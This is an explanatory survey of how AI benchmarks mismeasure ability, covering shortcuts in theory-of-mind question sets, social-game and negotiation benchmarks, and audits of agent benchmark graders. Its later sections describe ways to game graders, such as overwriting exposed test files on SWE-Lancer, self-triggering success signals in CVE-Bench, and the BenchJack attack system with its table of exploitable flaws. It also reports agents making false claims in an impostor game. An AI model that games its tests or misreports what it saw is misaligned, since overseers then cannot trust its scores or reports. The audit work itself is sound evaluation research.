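Some benchmarks test theory of mind by asking what characters in short stories believe. The questions become more complex when they involve more people, much as multi-hop questions do when they involve more facts. But the grader still compares one short answer with a stored one, and in many of these stories the answer is the name of a container.

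### Sally looks in the basket

Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. Where will Sally look for it when she comes back?

Sally will look in the basket, because she doesn't know that Anne moved the marble. Psychologists call this a *false-belief task* and have given it to children since the 1980s. To answer correctly, a child has to set aside what they know about the marble and consider what Sally knows. The standard test also includes a reality question (where is the marble now?) and a memory question (where was it at the beginning?), neither of which involves anyone's beliefs. A *second-order* question is about one person's belief about another's, such as where Anne thinks Sally will look.

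A simple rule also gives the right answer about Sally: report where the marble is when she leaves. A short program could apply this rule to a list of events without representing what anyone believes. The rule would fail if the box were made of glass, or if Anne phoned Sally to tell her about the move.

### New words for an old pattern

A model that never saw a test story in training can't have memorised it, but it may have learned a pattern from similar stories. *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (Shapira, Levy and colleagues, 2023) gives two stories that illustrate this. In one, a bottle full of beer is labelled "wine", and a man who has never seen the bottle before reads the label. In the other, a hard drive that holds only audio files is labelled "video files", and a newly hired engineer reads the label. The rule "people believe the label" is enough to answer a question about what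 either person believes. A search of the training data for the hard-drive story could find nothing even if the data contained hundreds of stories like it.

Shapira and colleagues also tried to check for contamination in SocialIQa, a set of about 38,000 questions on social situations. Its builders keep a second test set secret. If GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had memorised the public test questions, they should have done better on those than on the secret ones. The researchers compared 11 random samples of 100 questions from each set and found no significant difference, which they considered inconclusive. Even a clear result wouldn't have ruled out the models' using a learned pattern, because they may have seen SocialIQa's training questions or similar examples, and anything they learned from those would probably help with both test sets.

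Patterns can also come from general knowledge. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) gives the example of a story in which Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom. A model might correctly predict that Anne will look in the kitchen simply because forks are usually in kitchens.

Developers can also hide a weakness by training a model on each test item it fails. Hu and colleagues compare this to a program that answers multiplication problems from a table and adds an entry whenever it gets one wrong, which raises its scores without teaching it to multiply.

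### Changing the stories

In 2023, two groups altered the standard stories to see whether language models would still answer correctly. The models are long out of date, but the experiments show what altering the stories can reveal.

Shapira and colleagues took stories from an earlier study that claimed theory of mind had emerged in language models. They changed one detail at a time, often so that the character should know the truth. In the original stories about a moved object, GPT-4 was right about the character's belief 97.5% of the time. When the containers were transparent, or the object was on them instead of in them, it was never right. An older model, davinci-002, scored 66.7% and 71.4% on the same two changes.

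The experiment used only 73 items about moved objects, so the exact percentages mean little, but chance is unlikely to explain a fall from nearly perfect to zero. GPT-4 may have learned that the character in such a story is always mistaken. But it could use some new information, since it scored 83.3% when someone trustworthy told the character about the move.

van Duijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2023), in *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models on the original stories, on versions with new names and objects, and on completely new stories about the same kind of belief. Scores on the Sally and Anne tests fell as the stories moved away from the originals. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did better than children aged seven and eight on most versions, but substantially worse on second-order questions about completely new stories. The children had also set a low bar, probably because they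 had to type their answers and explain them.

On the Strange Stories test, the larger models trained to follow instructions did about as well on new stories as on the originals. The test is about lies, jokes, sarcasm and other remarks that people don't mean literally. In one story, a girl hopes for a rabbit for Christmas, gets a pile of books, and says she is really happy with them. The model has to say whether what she said is true and why she said it.

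The researchers conclude that these models' skill with non-literal language does generalise, and suggest that the models could learn it from the many examples in books and online forums. But a pattern as common as polite thanks for a disappointing present would also work in a new setting, so rewriting a story exposes a shortcut only if it breaks the pattern the shortcut depends on.

### A search for simple rules

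Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, used a language model to look for these patterns in eight sets of theory-of-mind questions. Their search has four steps:

1. Give the model a small sample of stories, questions and answers, and ask it to suggest simple rules that might produce the answers.
2. Turn each rule into a short program that does no learning.
3. Run the program on other questions from the set. Compare its accuracy with random guessing or with always giving the most common answer, whichever does better.
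4. Count the rule as a shortcut if it beats that baseline by at least 20 percentage points and the difference is statistically significant.

A separate check measures how well superficial features, such as the length of an answer option and the number of words it shares with the story, predict whether an answer is correct. The score runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association), and a set fails at 0.15.

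Four of the eight sets failed at least one check. The worst was Hi-ToM, which includes questions with up to four levels of belief. Its shortcut resembles the rule about Sally. When asked where Nathan thinks Emma thinks Jack thinks the beans are, a model can ignore Emma and Jack and answer with where the beans were when Nathan left.

| Question set | Rules | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Hi-ToM | Give the object's location when the first person in the chain left | 95% overall, 99% on third- and fourth-order questions |
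| ExploreToM | For rooms, give the only or most prominent one; for containers, give the last one mentioned | 87% overall |
| FANToM | Say a person knows something if their name is in the extract; reject any option saying the text "does not provide" the information | 86% where the rules apply |
| ToMi | Give the last container if the question says "really" or "now", and the first if it says "beginning" | 75% overall |

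ToMi's two rules don't show that its belief questions contain a shortcut, because they are meant for reality and memory questions, which don't require reasoning about beliefs. When Shapira and colleagues adapted 30 ToMi stories, GPT-3.5 answered all the reality questions and 90% of the memory questions correctly, but only 73% of the first-order belief questions and 40% of the second-order ones. A model can therefore score well on ToMi overall while doing poorly on its belief questions.

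A set can also pass the audit and contain shortcuts. Suppose guessing is right half the time, and a rule is always right on a quarter of the questions but no help on the rest. The rule would raise overall accuracy by only 12.5 percentage points, too little to count as a shortcut in the audit. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that their search may have missed some shortcuts.

### Why beliefs are easier to fake than intentions

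Shortcuts were most common in questions that required only *state tracking*, which means recording where things are and who was present. Questions about intentions were much harder to answer with shortcuts.

In a computer-generated story, the list of events usually determines where a character believes an object is. If one program can work out the stored answer from those events, another can often recover it with a simpler rule. The events are less likely to determine a character's intention. If a man moves a banana out of his friend's reach, he may be playing a trick, tidying up or saving it for himself. The right answer depends on what the rest of the story suggests about him.

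However, Zhong and colleagues compared whole question sets, which also differ in how they were built. Two of the sets that passed, OpenToM and ToMATO, include questions about locations or beliefs, so belief questions don't have to contain an obvious shortcut. A better comparison would run the same search on belief and intention questions about the same stories.

### Training with and without the shortcuts

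Zhong and colleagues then trained small Qwen2.5 models in two main ways. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to produce the stored answer directly. Their version of reinforcement learning has the model write out its reasoning first, then rewards it for a correct final answer in the right format.

Training on ExploreToM, one of the sets with shortcuts, raised the larger model's score on that set from 62.0% to about 95% with either method, but its score on Hi-ToM fell from 43.6% to about 35%. The skill learned on ExploreToM therefore didn't carry over to Hi-ToM. However, the fall isn't a reliable measure of theory of mind, because Hi-ToM has a different shortcut.

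The reasoning also got worse. Language models rated its logic 4.5 out of 10 on average before training and 1.0 after. In one example, a model trained on shortcut data worked out what Jack believed about some beans, then gave the same answer for what Nathan thinks Emma thinks Jack thinks.

The researchers repeated the training on the four sets that had passed the audit. MMToM and MuMA-ToM use videos as well as text. The last two rows of the table show scores after GPT-5 rewrote the stories to reverse the right answer, for example by changing "like" to "dislike".

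| Test | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenToM | 46.4% | 83.1% | 89.1% |
| OpenToM, second-order only | 45.7% | 77.3% | 87.7% |
| ToMATO | 67.5% | 87.9% | 90.0% |
| MMToM and MuMA-ToM, average | 44.2% | 74.8% | 82.2% |
| OpenToM, answers reversed | 46.0% | 66.0% | 81.2% |
| ToMATO, answers reversed | 68.0% | 73.8% | 85.3% |

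Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning both reached 95.0% on OpenToM's first-order questions, excluding those about attitudes, so the advantage of reinforcement learning was in the second-order questions. A model trained with reinforcement learning on first-order questions alone got 74.3% of the second-order questions right, compared with 65.3% after supervised fine-tuning.

The reversed stories are the best test for remaining shortcuts, since a model that ignores the decisive fact will give its old answer. If a model gets a share *a* of the original questions right and a share *b* of the reversed ones, it must get at least *a + b − 1* of the pairs completely right. So among the questions it got right originally, the share it also gets right after the reversal is at least

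(a + b − 1) / a

On OpenToM, this minimum is 79% for reinforcement learning and 59% for supervised fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model may therefore have learned shortcuts from a set that had passed the audit. Some rewritten stories were ambiguous, though, which would lower both figures.

### Mary and the mouldy crisps

A model can identify a belief without using it to predict what someone will do. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tests this with 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model answers separately whether Mary knows about the mould, whether she will pay for the crisps or report them, and, if she paid, whether that was reasonable.

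The newest model in the published results is GPT-5, from August 2025. The table shows it with four other strong models. Random guessing would score 50% on every question.

| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-4.5-preview | 97.0% | 67.8% | 26.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |

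Gu and colleagues conclude that models can work out what people know but often fail to apply what they have worked out, which would matter in interactive tasks. In another story, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep a safe distance and call animal control, although the neighbour could not have known about the snake.

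But the awareness question also has a shortcut, because the main character is unaware in every story. The right answer is always no, so a model that always answered no would score 100%. Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, scored 91.8% on this question, while a version three times its size scored 62.1%. The smaller model's score looks more like the result of a habit of answering no than of understanding what Mary knows. Adding stories in which the character knows the truth would show how much of the high scores comes from this habit.

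That shortcut probably doesn't fully explain the gap. When Gu and colleagues reminded Claude 3.5 Sonnet of its own answer about awareness, its behaviour score rose from 67.0% to 96.9% and its judgment score from 24.9% to 84.1%. The model could use the belief but often didn't without a reminder. Asking it to think step by step helped much less, raising the behaviour score to 77.2%.

### Failures can mislead too

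Another possible explanation for the judgment scores is that models misinterpret the question. A model asked whether Mary's purchase was reasonable might instead assess whether buying mouldy crisps is a good idea. It would then fail even if it could identify that Mary was unaware of the mould.

Hu and colleagues warn that failures on theory-of-mind tests can have many such causes. To answer a question about a transparent bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate", a model has to understand transparency as well as belief. People also do worse on altered stories like this, though not as badly as language models. The wording can also mislead. If a story mentions that a character can't taste what is in the bag, a reader may assume that this detail matters and that the character must rely on the label.

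GPT-4's score of zero on transparent containers could therefore reflect a problem with understanding transparency, reasoning about beliefs, or combining the two. A control question about what someone can see inside a transparent box would help separate these possibilities. Hu and colleagues recommend such controls, and also recommend measuring human performance instead of assuming it is perfect.

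### Is tracking part of theory of mind?

To predict where Sally will look, people also have to track where the marble was and what she saw. A model that tracks both reliably may have part of theory of mind rather than a substitute for it.

Whether a model that answers these questions correctly is reasoning about beliefs depends partly on the definition. Hu and colleagues distinguish between giving the answers that people give and reaching them by the same kind of computation. A rule that always matched people's answers would satisfy the first definition but might not satisfy the second, which they prefer. They imagine a robot programmed to touch its forehead whenever it sees a red dot. It would pass the mirror test, a standard test of whether an animal or child recognises its own reflection, without recognising itself. But cognitive scientists disagree about how people work out what others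 believe, so it isn't clear which computation a model would have to match.

A benchmark can partly avoid this disagreement by varying the task, for example by having Anne phone Sally to tell her the object has moved. A program that records what each person has seen and been told would still be right, and it seems fair to count keeping such a record as part of theory of mind. The rule about leaving the room works only when people learn things by being present, and choosing the last container mentioned ignores the people altogether.

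### Do extra levels of belief make shortcuts easier?

In Hi-ToM, the simple rule was even more accurate on third- and fourth-order questions than on the whole set. A model that Zhong and colleagues trained on Hi-ToM showed the same pattern, scoring above 95% on those questions and 89.5% on first- and second-order ones. Longer chains should be harder for anyone working through the beliefs one at a time, but the rule uses only the first person in the chain, however long the chain is. These results therefore fit the argument from complexity.

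But an extra level can also make the rule fail. In the second-order test that van Duijn and colleagues used, Sally and Anne are in a park with an ice-cream van by the fountain. Anne goes home for her wallet. The ice-cream man tells Sally that he is moving to the swings, then meets Anne and tells her too, without Sally knowing. Sally goes to Anne's house, where Anne's mother says that Anne has gone to buy ice cream. The question is where Sally thinks Anne went.

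The answer is the fountain, because Sally thinks Anne hasn't heard about the move. Hi-ToM's rule, which uses what was true when Sally left the park, would give the swings. A rule based on when Anne left would give the right answer, so a benchmark of only stories like this would have a different shortcut. To prevent both shortcuts, its builders would need to include some stories where the first rule fails and some where the second does.

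No good comparison across more levels of belief exists yet. Zhong and colleagues did not test beyond second-order questions on the sets that passed their audit, because every higher-order set they could find contained heavy shortcuts.

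## What does winning a social game or closing a deal show?

A model only has to name a container to answer a question about Sally, but an agent that plays a game or negotiates has to act, see how the other side responds, and act again. Benchmarks with live partners usually grade the result, such as who won, whom the players voted out, or whether the two sides made a deal. An agent can sometimes get a good result without understanding its partner at all.

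### Predicting a partner without adapting

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, distinguish *literal* theory of mind, which is predicting what another agent will do, from *functional* theory of mind, which is adapting to that agent. We expect a person who can predict a partner to use the prediction, but Riemer and colleagues argue that we can't assume this about language models.

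They measure the first ability by the share of the partner's moves that a model predicts correctly. They measure the second by *regret*, the reward an agent misses by not playing the best response to its partner:

regret = Σ (r*_t − r_t)

Here r_t is the agent's reward in round t, and r*_t is the reward for the best response.

The simplest experiment is 100 rounds of Rock, Paper, Scissors against a partner that always plays the same move. A win earns 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. An agent that always plays the winning move has zero regret, while one that plays at random has a regret of about 1 per round.

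| Player | Moves predicted | Regret per round if it followed its predictions | Actual regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.039 | 0.083 |
| LLAMA-2 70B | 96.8% | 0.048 | 0.971 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.050 | 0.542 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distilled 32B | 63.7% | 0.544 | 0.074 |

LLAMA-2 70B predicted nearly every move its opponent made but played only about as well as chance. Similarly, models correctly answered that a story character, Mary, hadn't seen the mould in the crisps, but failed to predict that she would pay for them.

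Failing to use a prediction may not be the whole explanation. When the researchers told a newer model, LLAMA-3 70B, what its partner would play next and stressed that it should maximise its reward, its regret was 0.153. Its regret fell to 0.103 when they also removed the table of rewards from the prompt. Riemer and colleagues suspect that these models struggled to reason over long prompts. All the models are now old, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

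The last row of the table matters more for benchmarks. The DeepSeek model, which reasons at length before it answers, played almost perfectly although it correctly predicted fewer than two-thirds of its partner's moves. An agent can play this well by repeating whatever won last time, without predicting what its partner will do. The simple learning program also wins by recording which moves have worked.

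Such a rule can fail against a partner that reacts to the agent's moves. If the partner copies the agent's previous move, for example, repeating a winning move leads to a tie. The DeepSeek model's regret rose from 0.074 to 0.906 against a partner with this tit-for-tat style. The model also did much worse in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but slightly better in a game where both players gain by coordinating.

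### Winning with false statements

*QUACK* (Yuan, Song and colleagues, 2026) checks what agents say during a game as well as who wins. Six players move around a map of ten rooms, and one of them is secretly an impostor who can kill the others. The five crew members have tasks to complete and can see only what happens in the room they are in. When someone finds a body or calls a meeting, the survivors discuss what they saw and vote on whom to eject.

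The game engine records every player's position at every step. A program uses this record to work out where each player went and whom they could see. A language model breaks each message into separate claims, such as "I was in the kitchen" or "I saw Alice leave". Ordinary code then compares each claim with the record for the relevant period and marks it as true, false, partly right or impossible to check.

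A person reviewed 200 claims and found one mistake in the extraction or the verdict. In a separate sample of 20 messages, the language model found 220 of the 223 claims. Checking errors are therefore unlikely to explain much of the results.

Over 270 games with three models, 15.1% of the crew's checkable claims about places and sightings were false. The paper's abstract gives this as the rate for the strongest agent, but the results show it covers all three models together. Of the accusations, 11.5% had no support from anything the accuser had seen or from another player's earlier accusation in the same meeting.

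GPT-5.5 won the most games as the crew, 81.1%, but 16.4% of its claims about places and sightings were false. Claude Opus 4.7 won 74.4%, and 11.5% of its claims were false. The difference in wins is only six games out of 90, so false claims may still do some harm. But the win rate doesn't measure how accurately an agent reports what it saw.

A false claim isn't necessarily a shortcut, since an agent may have misremembered where it was. The accusations are also hard to interpret. About 43% of them followed an earlier accusation of the same player, and these accusers may have weighed the testimony carefully or just repeated it.

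The crew can also win without identifying the impostor, by finishing its tasks or surviving until time runs out. Shindo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SocialGrid*, found a similar problem with impostor wins. In their version, impostors won about 93% of games, largely because the crews failed to finish their tasks in time, even with a program suggesting routes. An impostor could therefore win many games without being good at deception. The crews were also poor at finding impostors, with 29.9% of their votes correct, compared with 33% for random votes.

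### Asking the players in private

A correct vote may be a guess. Karpov, Grigorenko and Ayuyev (2026), in *MafiaScope*, try to detect such guesses by questioning agents during games of Mafia, in which a secret minority tries to eliminate the other players. After each public message, their program copies every surviving agent's conversation and asks questions in the copy, such as who is in the Mafia, how confident the agent is, or who it thinks suspects it. The questions and answers never enter the conversation that the agent uses to play.

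In 30 games played by a DeepSeek model, players outside the Mafia voted for the person they had just privately ranked as most suspicious in 176 of 204 cases, or 86%. Random votes would have matched 23.5% of the time. The private answers are therefore related to what the agents do.

One game illustrates why votes alone don't show what players believe. Two Mafia members, Logan and then Finley, criticised Gray. Bailey had ranked Logan as the most suspicious player, but put Gray first after Finley's message. In answer to a separate question, Bailey still described Gray as an innocent villager, with confidence falling only from 80 to 75. Bailey and four others later voted for Gray. Bailey may have followed the group instead of drawing a conclusion about Gray's role.

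An agent's stated confidence doesn't reliably show whether it inferred a role or guessed it. When agents gave a confidence of at least 80%, their confidence averaged 89.6%, but they were right about the role only 61.4% of the time. Karpov and colleagues also asked the same question five times at each of nine points in the games, and 47% of the pairs of answers disagreed. A single private answer is therefore weak evidence of what an agent believes, although the disagreements were concentrated in introductions and night-time decisions.

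For 11 votes, the researchers also returned to a saved decision, replaced the agent's message and let the game continue, using 20 versions of each message. For one decision by a player called Dana, the villagers won three of the 20 continuations.

These replays can suggest which decisions mattered, but they can't show that a different message caused a different result. Each version ran only once, so luck could explain the difference, and many versions changed both the wording and the vote. To tell whether an agent inferred its vote or guessed, an experimenter could change one piece of evidence before the vote and replay each version many times. The vote should change with the evidence only if the agent was drawing an inference from it.

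### A deal at the wrong price

Closing a deal is an even weaker sign of success than winning a game, because a bad deal still counts as closed. Microsoft Research's *SocialReasoning-Bench* (2026) uses two settings to test agents that act for a user. In one, the agent arranges a meeting with another person's agent. It is given the value its user places on each slot, and at least three slots are free on both calendars. In the other, the agent buys a product from a seller whose first offer is always above the user's limit.

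Four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed nearly all the tasks. To measure how well they did, Microsoft Research calculated *outcome optimality*, the share of the available value that the agent won for its user. For a purchase, this is

(buyer's limit − price) / (buyer's limit − seller's limit)

Suppose the buyer will pay up to $100 and the seller will accept $60. A price of $95 closes the deal but scores only 5/40, or 0.125. In the experiment, purchases by all four models scored at or near zero.

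A good outcome can also be luck, because the other side may happen to propose a good slot. A second score, *due diligence*, compares each of the agent's decisions with what a fixed procedure would have done in the same situation. The procedure gathers information first, opens with a position that favours the user, and concedes only when better options run out. Microsoft Research sorts the results into four groups, with 0.5 as the dividing line on both scores:

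| | Low diligence | High diligence |
|---|---|---|
| Good outcome | Lucky | Robust |
| Poor outcome | Negligent | Ineffective |

GPT-4.1 was negligent in 95% of purchases. The other three models were ineffective in about 90%, meaning they followed a sensible process but still paid too much. Gemini 3 Flash was robust in 90% of the calendar tasks.

If the benchmark graded only completion, giving in early would be a good shortcut, because it takes less work than negotiating and produces an agreement just as reliably. Similarly, an agent in the meeting example could book a free slot without asking anyone about their preferences. But only the negligent results look like this shortcut, since the ineffective agents did much of the work and achieved little.

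Instructions to consult every source and push for the best result raised GPT-5.4's outcome score by 0.21 on the calendar tasks and 0.12 on the purchasing tasks. Some of its poor results therefore came from low effort rather than lack of ability.

The diligence score rewards similarity to one procedure, so an agent with a different but effective strategy could score badly. An agent could also earn a high score by copying the steps without understanding the other side. Running the fixed procedure against the same seller would show whether that procedure gets good prices.

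### The case for letting the rules decide

Checking conversations and processes often requires a language model as a judge. He, Zhou and Sap (2026), in *SOCIALGYM*, argue that such judges are expensive and subjective, and can favour longer answers or text like their own. Their 22 games, from Rock, Paper, Scissors to Werewolves, avoid this because the rules determine every result, so the same match always gets the same grade, however persuasive the agents sound.

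*What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence for this concern. In its tasks, two agents with private information agree on a plan, such as how to split a bill, and then each record it. A program checks that the records match and satisfy both sides' private conditions, and a language model checks that the conversation supports the plan. Of the conversations that a judge rated at least 8 out of 10 for achieving the agent's goal, 36% failed this combined test.

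The ratings could also rank two models in the opposite order from the program's check. GPT-5.6 Luna had a slightly higher average goal rating than Gemini 3.7 Flash (9.61 versus 9.54), but its plans passed the check less often (73.8% versus 87.1% of the time).

The program alone would have passed too many plans, though. Plans made by Qwen3-8B, a small model, passed it 49.6% of the time, but only 20.4% also passed the conversation check. Some agents recorded a workable plan that contradicted what they had said, or claimed authority they didn't have. Failing the conversation check doesn't always mean the program's pass was unearned, because the check also covers faults such as repetitive exchanges.

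He and colleagues found much closer agreement between a judge's scores and game outcomes. When they compared pairs of players in the same game, the scores matched the outcome 92.5% of the time, counting the judge's ties as half. This is only partly reassuring, because a judge that reads a whole game may be able to see who won. Deciding the winner by a fixed rule removes doubt about who won, but it doesn't identify the ability the winner used.

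### When is a simple rule good play?

Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest of the ten models that He and colleagues tested, came last overall but first in three games. One was Sheriff of Nottingham, in which merchants try to smuggle goods past a sheriff, who can inspect their bags or accept a bribe. When merchants offered a bribe, they were smuggling 85% of the time, compared with 29% of the time when they didn't.

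Qwen3-1.7B inspected 84% of the bags that came with a bribe. GPT-5-mini inspected 20% and GPT-4o 29%, and both often took the money. A bribe earned the sheriff slightly more gold than an inspection, but it let the smuggling merchant gain even more, and the player with the most gold wins. The choices GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o made would have been better if the aim had been to earn gold rather than to beat the merchants.

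The simple rule "inspect anyone who offers a bribe" works well against these merchants, but it would stop working if honest merchants started to offer bribes as bait. The rule is a shortcut if the benchmark is meant to measure how well an agent detects lies, because it ignores everything else the merchant says. If the aim is only to beat these particular opponents, using their habits is part of the skill. Qwen3-1.7B may not have been following the rule, since a model that inspects most bags whether or not there is a bribe would behave the same way here.

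The model's results in another game make general social skill an unlikely explanation. As a villager in Werewolves, it cast 16% of its votes for a werewolf, compared with 43% for random voting.

The same question arises in Rock, Paper, Scissors, where choosing each move at random with equal probability is the equilibrium strategy, which no opponent can beat on average. This strategy is sensible against an expert, but always playing paper would do better against someone who always plays rock. Riemer and colleagues accept that equilibrium play suits a world where every player is optimal, but point out that people and language models are not.

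A useful test is therefore to change the partner and see whether the agent adapts its strategy appropriately. In a study by He and colleagues, GPT-5-mini wrote a playbook from ten of its own games of Werewolves. The playbook raised its win rate as the werewolves from 37% to 67% against the same model without the playbook. The advice may be good in general, or it may exploit GPT-5-mini's habits. Games against other models would help show which.

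Another test is to have a simple program do the same task. *CalBench* (2026), a benchmark for scheduling agents, compares language models with basic scheduling procedures and with the best schedule possible with full information. If a basic procedure does as well as the models, a high score is poor evidence that a model is reasoning about people.

### Complex games, but few changes in complexity

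These studies can show that a result is a poor measure of social ability. Most can't show that the problem gets worse as social tasks become more complex, because they didn't vary the complexity while keeping the rest of the task the same.

| Study | What changed | What it can show about complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Riemer and colleagues | Fixed or reactive partner | Effect of a more complex partner in three small games |
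| Shindo and colleagues | Size of the map | Effect of more space, not more social complexity |
| He and colleagues | The whole game | Little, because rules, players and goals change together |
| Microsoft Research | Instructions and hostility of the other side | Little, because every task has two agents |
| Kang and colleagues | One private fact | Little, because the two versions are equally complex |
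| Yuan and colleagues | Models in each role | Nothing direct, because every game has six players and one impostor |
| Karpov and colleagues | Questions and replayed messages | Nothing direct, because the main games have seven players |

Only Riemer and colleagues increased a task's social complexity in a controlled way, and their result goes against the simple version of the argument. The reactive partner made winning harder for the DeepSeek model in two of the three games, because the partner's behaviour also changed which moves earned points. A simple rule had a better chance of working with a fixed partner.

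Yuan and colleagues' game would allow a more direct test, since it supports more players and more impostors. Researchers could run it with 6, 10 and 14 players, keep the share of impostors about the same, and compare the win rate with the share of accusations backed by evidence. If the win rate held steady while the share of supported accusations fell, larger groups would be making it easier to win without identifying the impostors.

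## What flaws have audits found in the way agent benchmarks are scored?

A win or a closed deal can be a poor measure of ability even when the grader records it correctly, and graders also make mistakes. An audit looks for these mistakes by examining a benchmark's tasks, its grading code and sometimes the records of past attempts. Three audits from 2025 and 2026 cover many of the agent benchmarks that AI companies cite when they release a model.

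### Valid tasks and valid checks

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) separates two ways a score can go wrong. A benchmark can lack *task validity*, which means that an agent can complete each task if and only if it has the ability being tested. It can also lack *outcome validity*, which means that the grader passes an attempt if and only if the task is complete. These conditions also rule out impossible tasks and graders that reject correct work.

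The researchers studied 17 benchmarks that require several steps, chosen from those that eight leading AI developers had used between January 2024 and March 2025, plus some that had won academic awards. They wrote a checklist, which has 43 items according to ddkang, and scored ten open-source benchmarks, giving one point for each item satisfied. They also ran experiments to measure the effect of the flaws they found. Seven of the ten had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten left out information needed to interpret the scores.

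One item on the checklist is whether the benchmark's builders reported results for a trivial agent, such as one that does nothing. Only GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants, met this requirement. Testing a trivial agent takes almost no effort and would have exposed the best-known flaw the audit found.

### Passing by doing nothing

An agent that does nothing passes 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 6% of its retail tasks. In the tasks it passes, the customer wants something the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The correct final database is the same as the original, so the grader passes any agent that doesn't change it. An agent that sends the customer all the data it can find passes 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks, because it also passes tasks where the grader only looks for a short piece of text.

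Zhu and colleagues describe the first result as an overestimate of 38%. That is the error for the idle agent, which deserves a score of zero. An agent that looks up the ticket, explains the rule and refuses the change deserves to pass, but the grader passes both. An agent running GPT-4o scored about 35% on the airline tasks, less than the idle agent's 38%, so it wasn't relying on this shortcut. The comparison still matters because 35% would look like a modest success without the idle agent's score.

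Agents that act without knowing the extra airline rules fail more tasks, as GPT-4o's lower score without the policy showed. But the gap between the two sets of tasks suggests that these rules may also create more requests that an agent has to refuse, and so more tasks that it can pass by doing nothing. Two sets of tasks can't establish a general pattern, especially since the builders chose how many forbidden requests to include.

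### Tests that miss the bug

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 SWE-bench tasks that people checked by hand, but its tests still accept some wrong patches. In one task, the agent has to make seaborn, a charting library, fit a curve to data with missing values. The test blanks out whole rows, so the x and y values are always missing together. One agent's patch removed the missing values from x and y separately and raised an error if different numbers remained. It passed, although it would fail on a dataset with a single missing x value.

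UTBoost, an earlier study by some of the same researchers, found wrong patches that passed on about 5% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 7.7% of those in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the original benchmark. Correcting these passes lowered agents' scores by only about two percentage points, but it changed 24% of the leaderboard positions for Verified and 41% for Lite because many agents had similar scores. Some of these passes may not be shortcuts. The seaborn patch, for example, looks like an honest attempt in which the agent overlooked a case.

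The tests in KernelBench, a benchmark for writing GPU kernels, ran each kernel on random numbers but never changed the shape of the data or its layout in memory. Zhu and colleagues had a language model write additional tests, checked them by hand, and ran them on kernels that another team's AI system had produced. The original tests had overstated the share of correct kernels by 31 percentage points.

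Some KernelBench tasks can be passed without doing the calculation they were meant to test, and the only fix is to change the task, because more tests wouldn't catch the shortcut. One task is to compute the mean of a softmax, an operation that turns n numbers into n positive numbers that add up to 1. The mean is therefore always 1/n, so a kernel that ignores the input and returns 1/n is right every time.

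A language-model judge can also accept wrong answers. One task in WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, is to find how long it takes to walk from one university to another and then drive to an airport. An agent answered 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive. The judge accepted this, although the times add up to 53 minutes and the stored answer was 63.

### How large are the errors?

Zhu and colleagues report that these flaws can misstate an agent's performance by up to 100% in relative terms. The extreme case is SWE-Lancer, where an agent could get a perfect score by overwriting the exposed test files, and all of that score would be error. The 100% figure is therefore an upper limit for an agent that fully exploits the flaw, not an estimate of the error in published scores.

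If someone can estimate how often a grader is wrong, they can try to correct the scores. In BIRD, a benchmark for turning questions into database queries, a check of a sample found that 11.65% of the stored queries were incorrect. If e is this share and p₀ is the reported score, the audit estimates the true success rate as

p = e + (1 − 2e)p₀

The leading system's score falls from 74.9% to about 69%. Given sampling error, the system could rank anywhere from first to thirteenth.

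The formula assumes that a wrong stored query always reverses the verdict, so it counts every failed attempt on such a question as correct. That assumption is unlikely to hold for weak models. One model's score rises from 6.3% to about 16%, mainly because the formula gives it credit for questions that it probably also got wrong, but with different errors from those in the stored queries. The corrected ranges are a useful warning against trusting close rankings, but they aren't reliable estimates of ability.

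The audit's clearest example of a repair is CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit security weaknesses in web applications. Several of the same researchers had built it, and they used the checklist to improve it. For one kind of attack, the grader looked for a command in the database log but didn't check that the command had run, which inflated performance by 32.5%. For another, agents could trigger the success signal themselves instead of making the application do it. The researchers noticed this flaw because agents kept passing that attack in trial runs. Fixing it lowered success rates by 10%.

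The reported total reduction in overestimation is 33 percentage points. The separate figures add up to more than that, perhaps because some attempts could pass because of either flaw.

### An automated attacker

Applying a checklist by hand takes time, and a person may miss flaws. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) automated the search in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* with BenchJack, a system that directs a coding agent to attack a benchmark. The agent first maps how the benchmark runs and grades attempts. It then looks for eight kinds of flaws and builds a program meant to get the highest possible score without doing the tasks.

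The table describes the eight kinds of flaw. The last column shows how many of the ten audited benchmarks had each flaw as a main cause of the successful attack. Four benchmarks had two main causes.

| Flaw | What goes wrong | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Poor isolation | The agent and the grader share an environment | 4 |
| Exposed answers | The agent can reach the reference solution | 2 |
| Running untrusted code | The grader executes something the agent supplied | 2 |
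| Manipulable judge | A judge model treats part of the agent's answer as instructions | 0 |
| Weak text matching | The grader accepts answers that merely contain the expected text | 1 |
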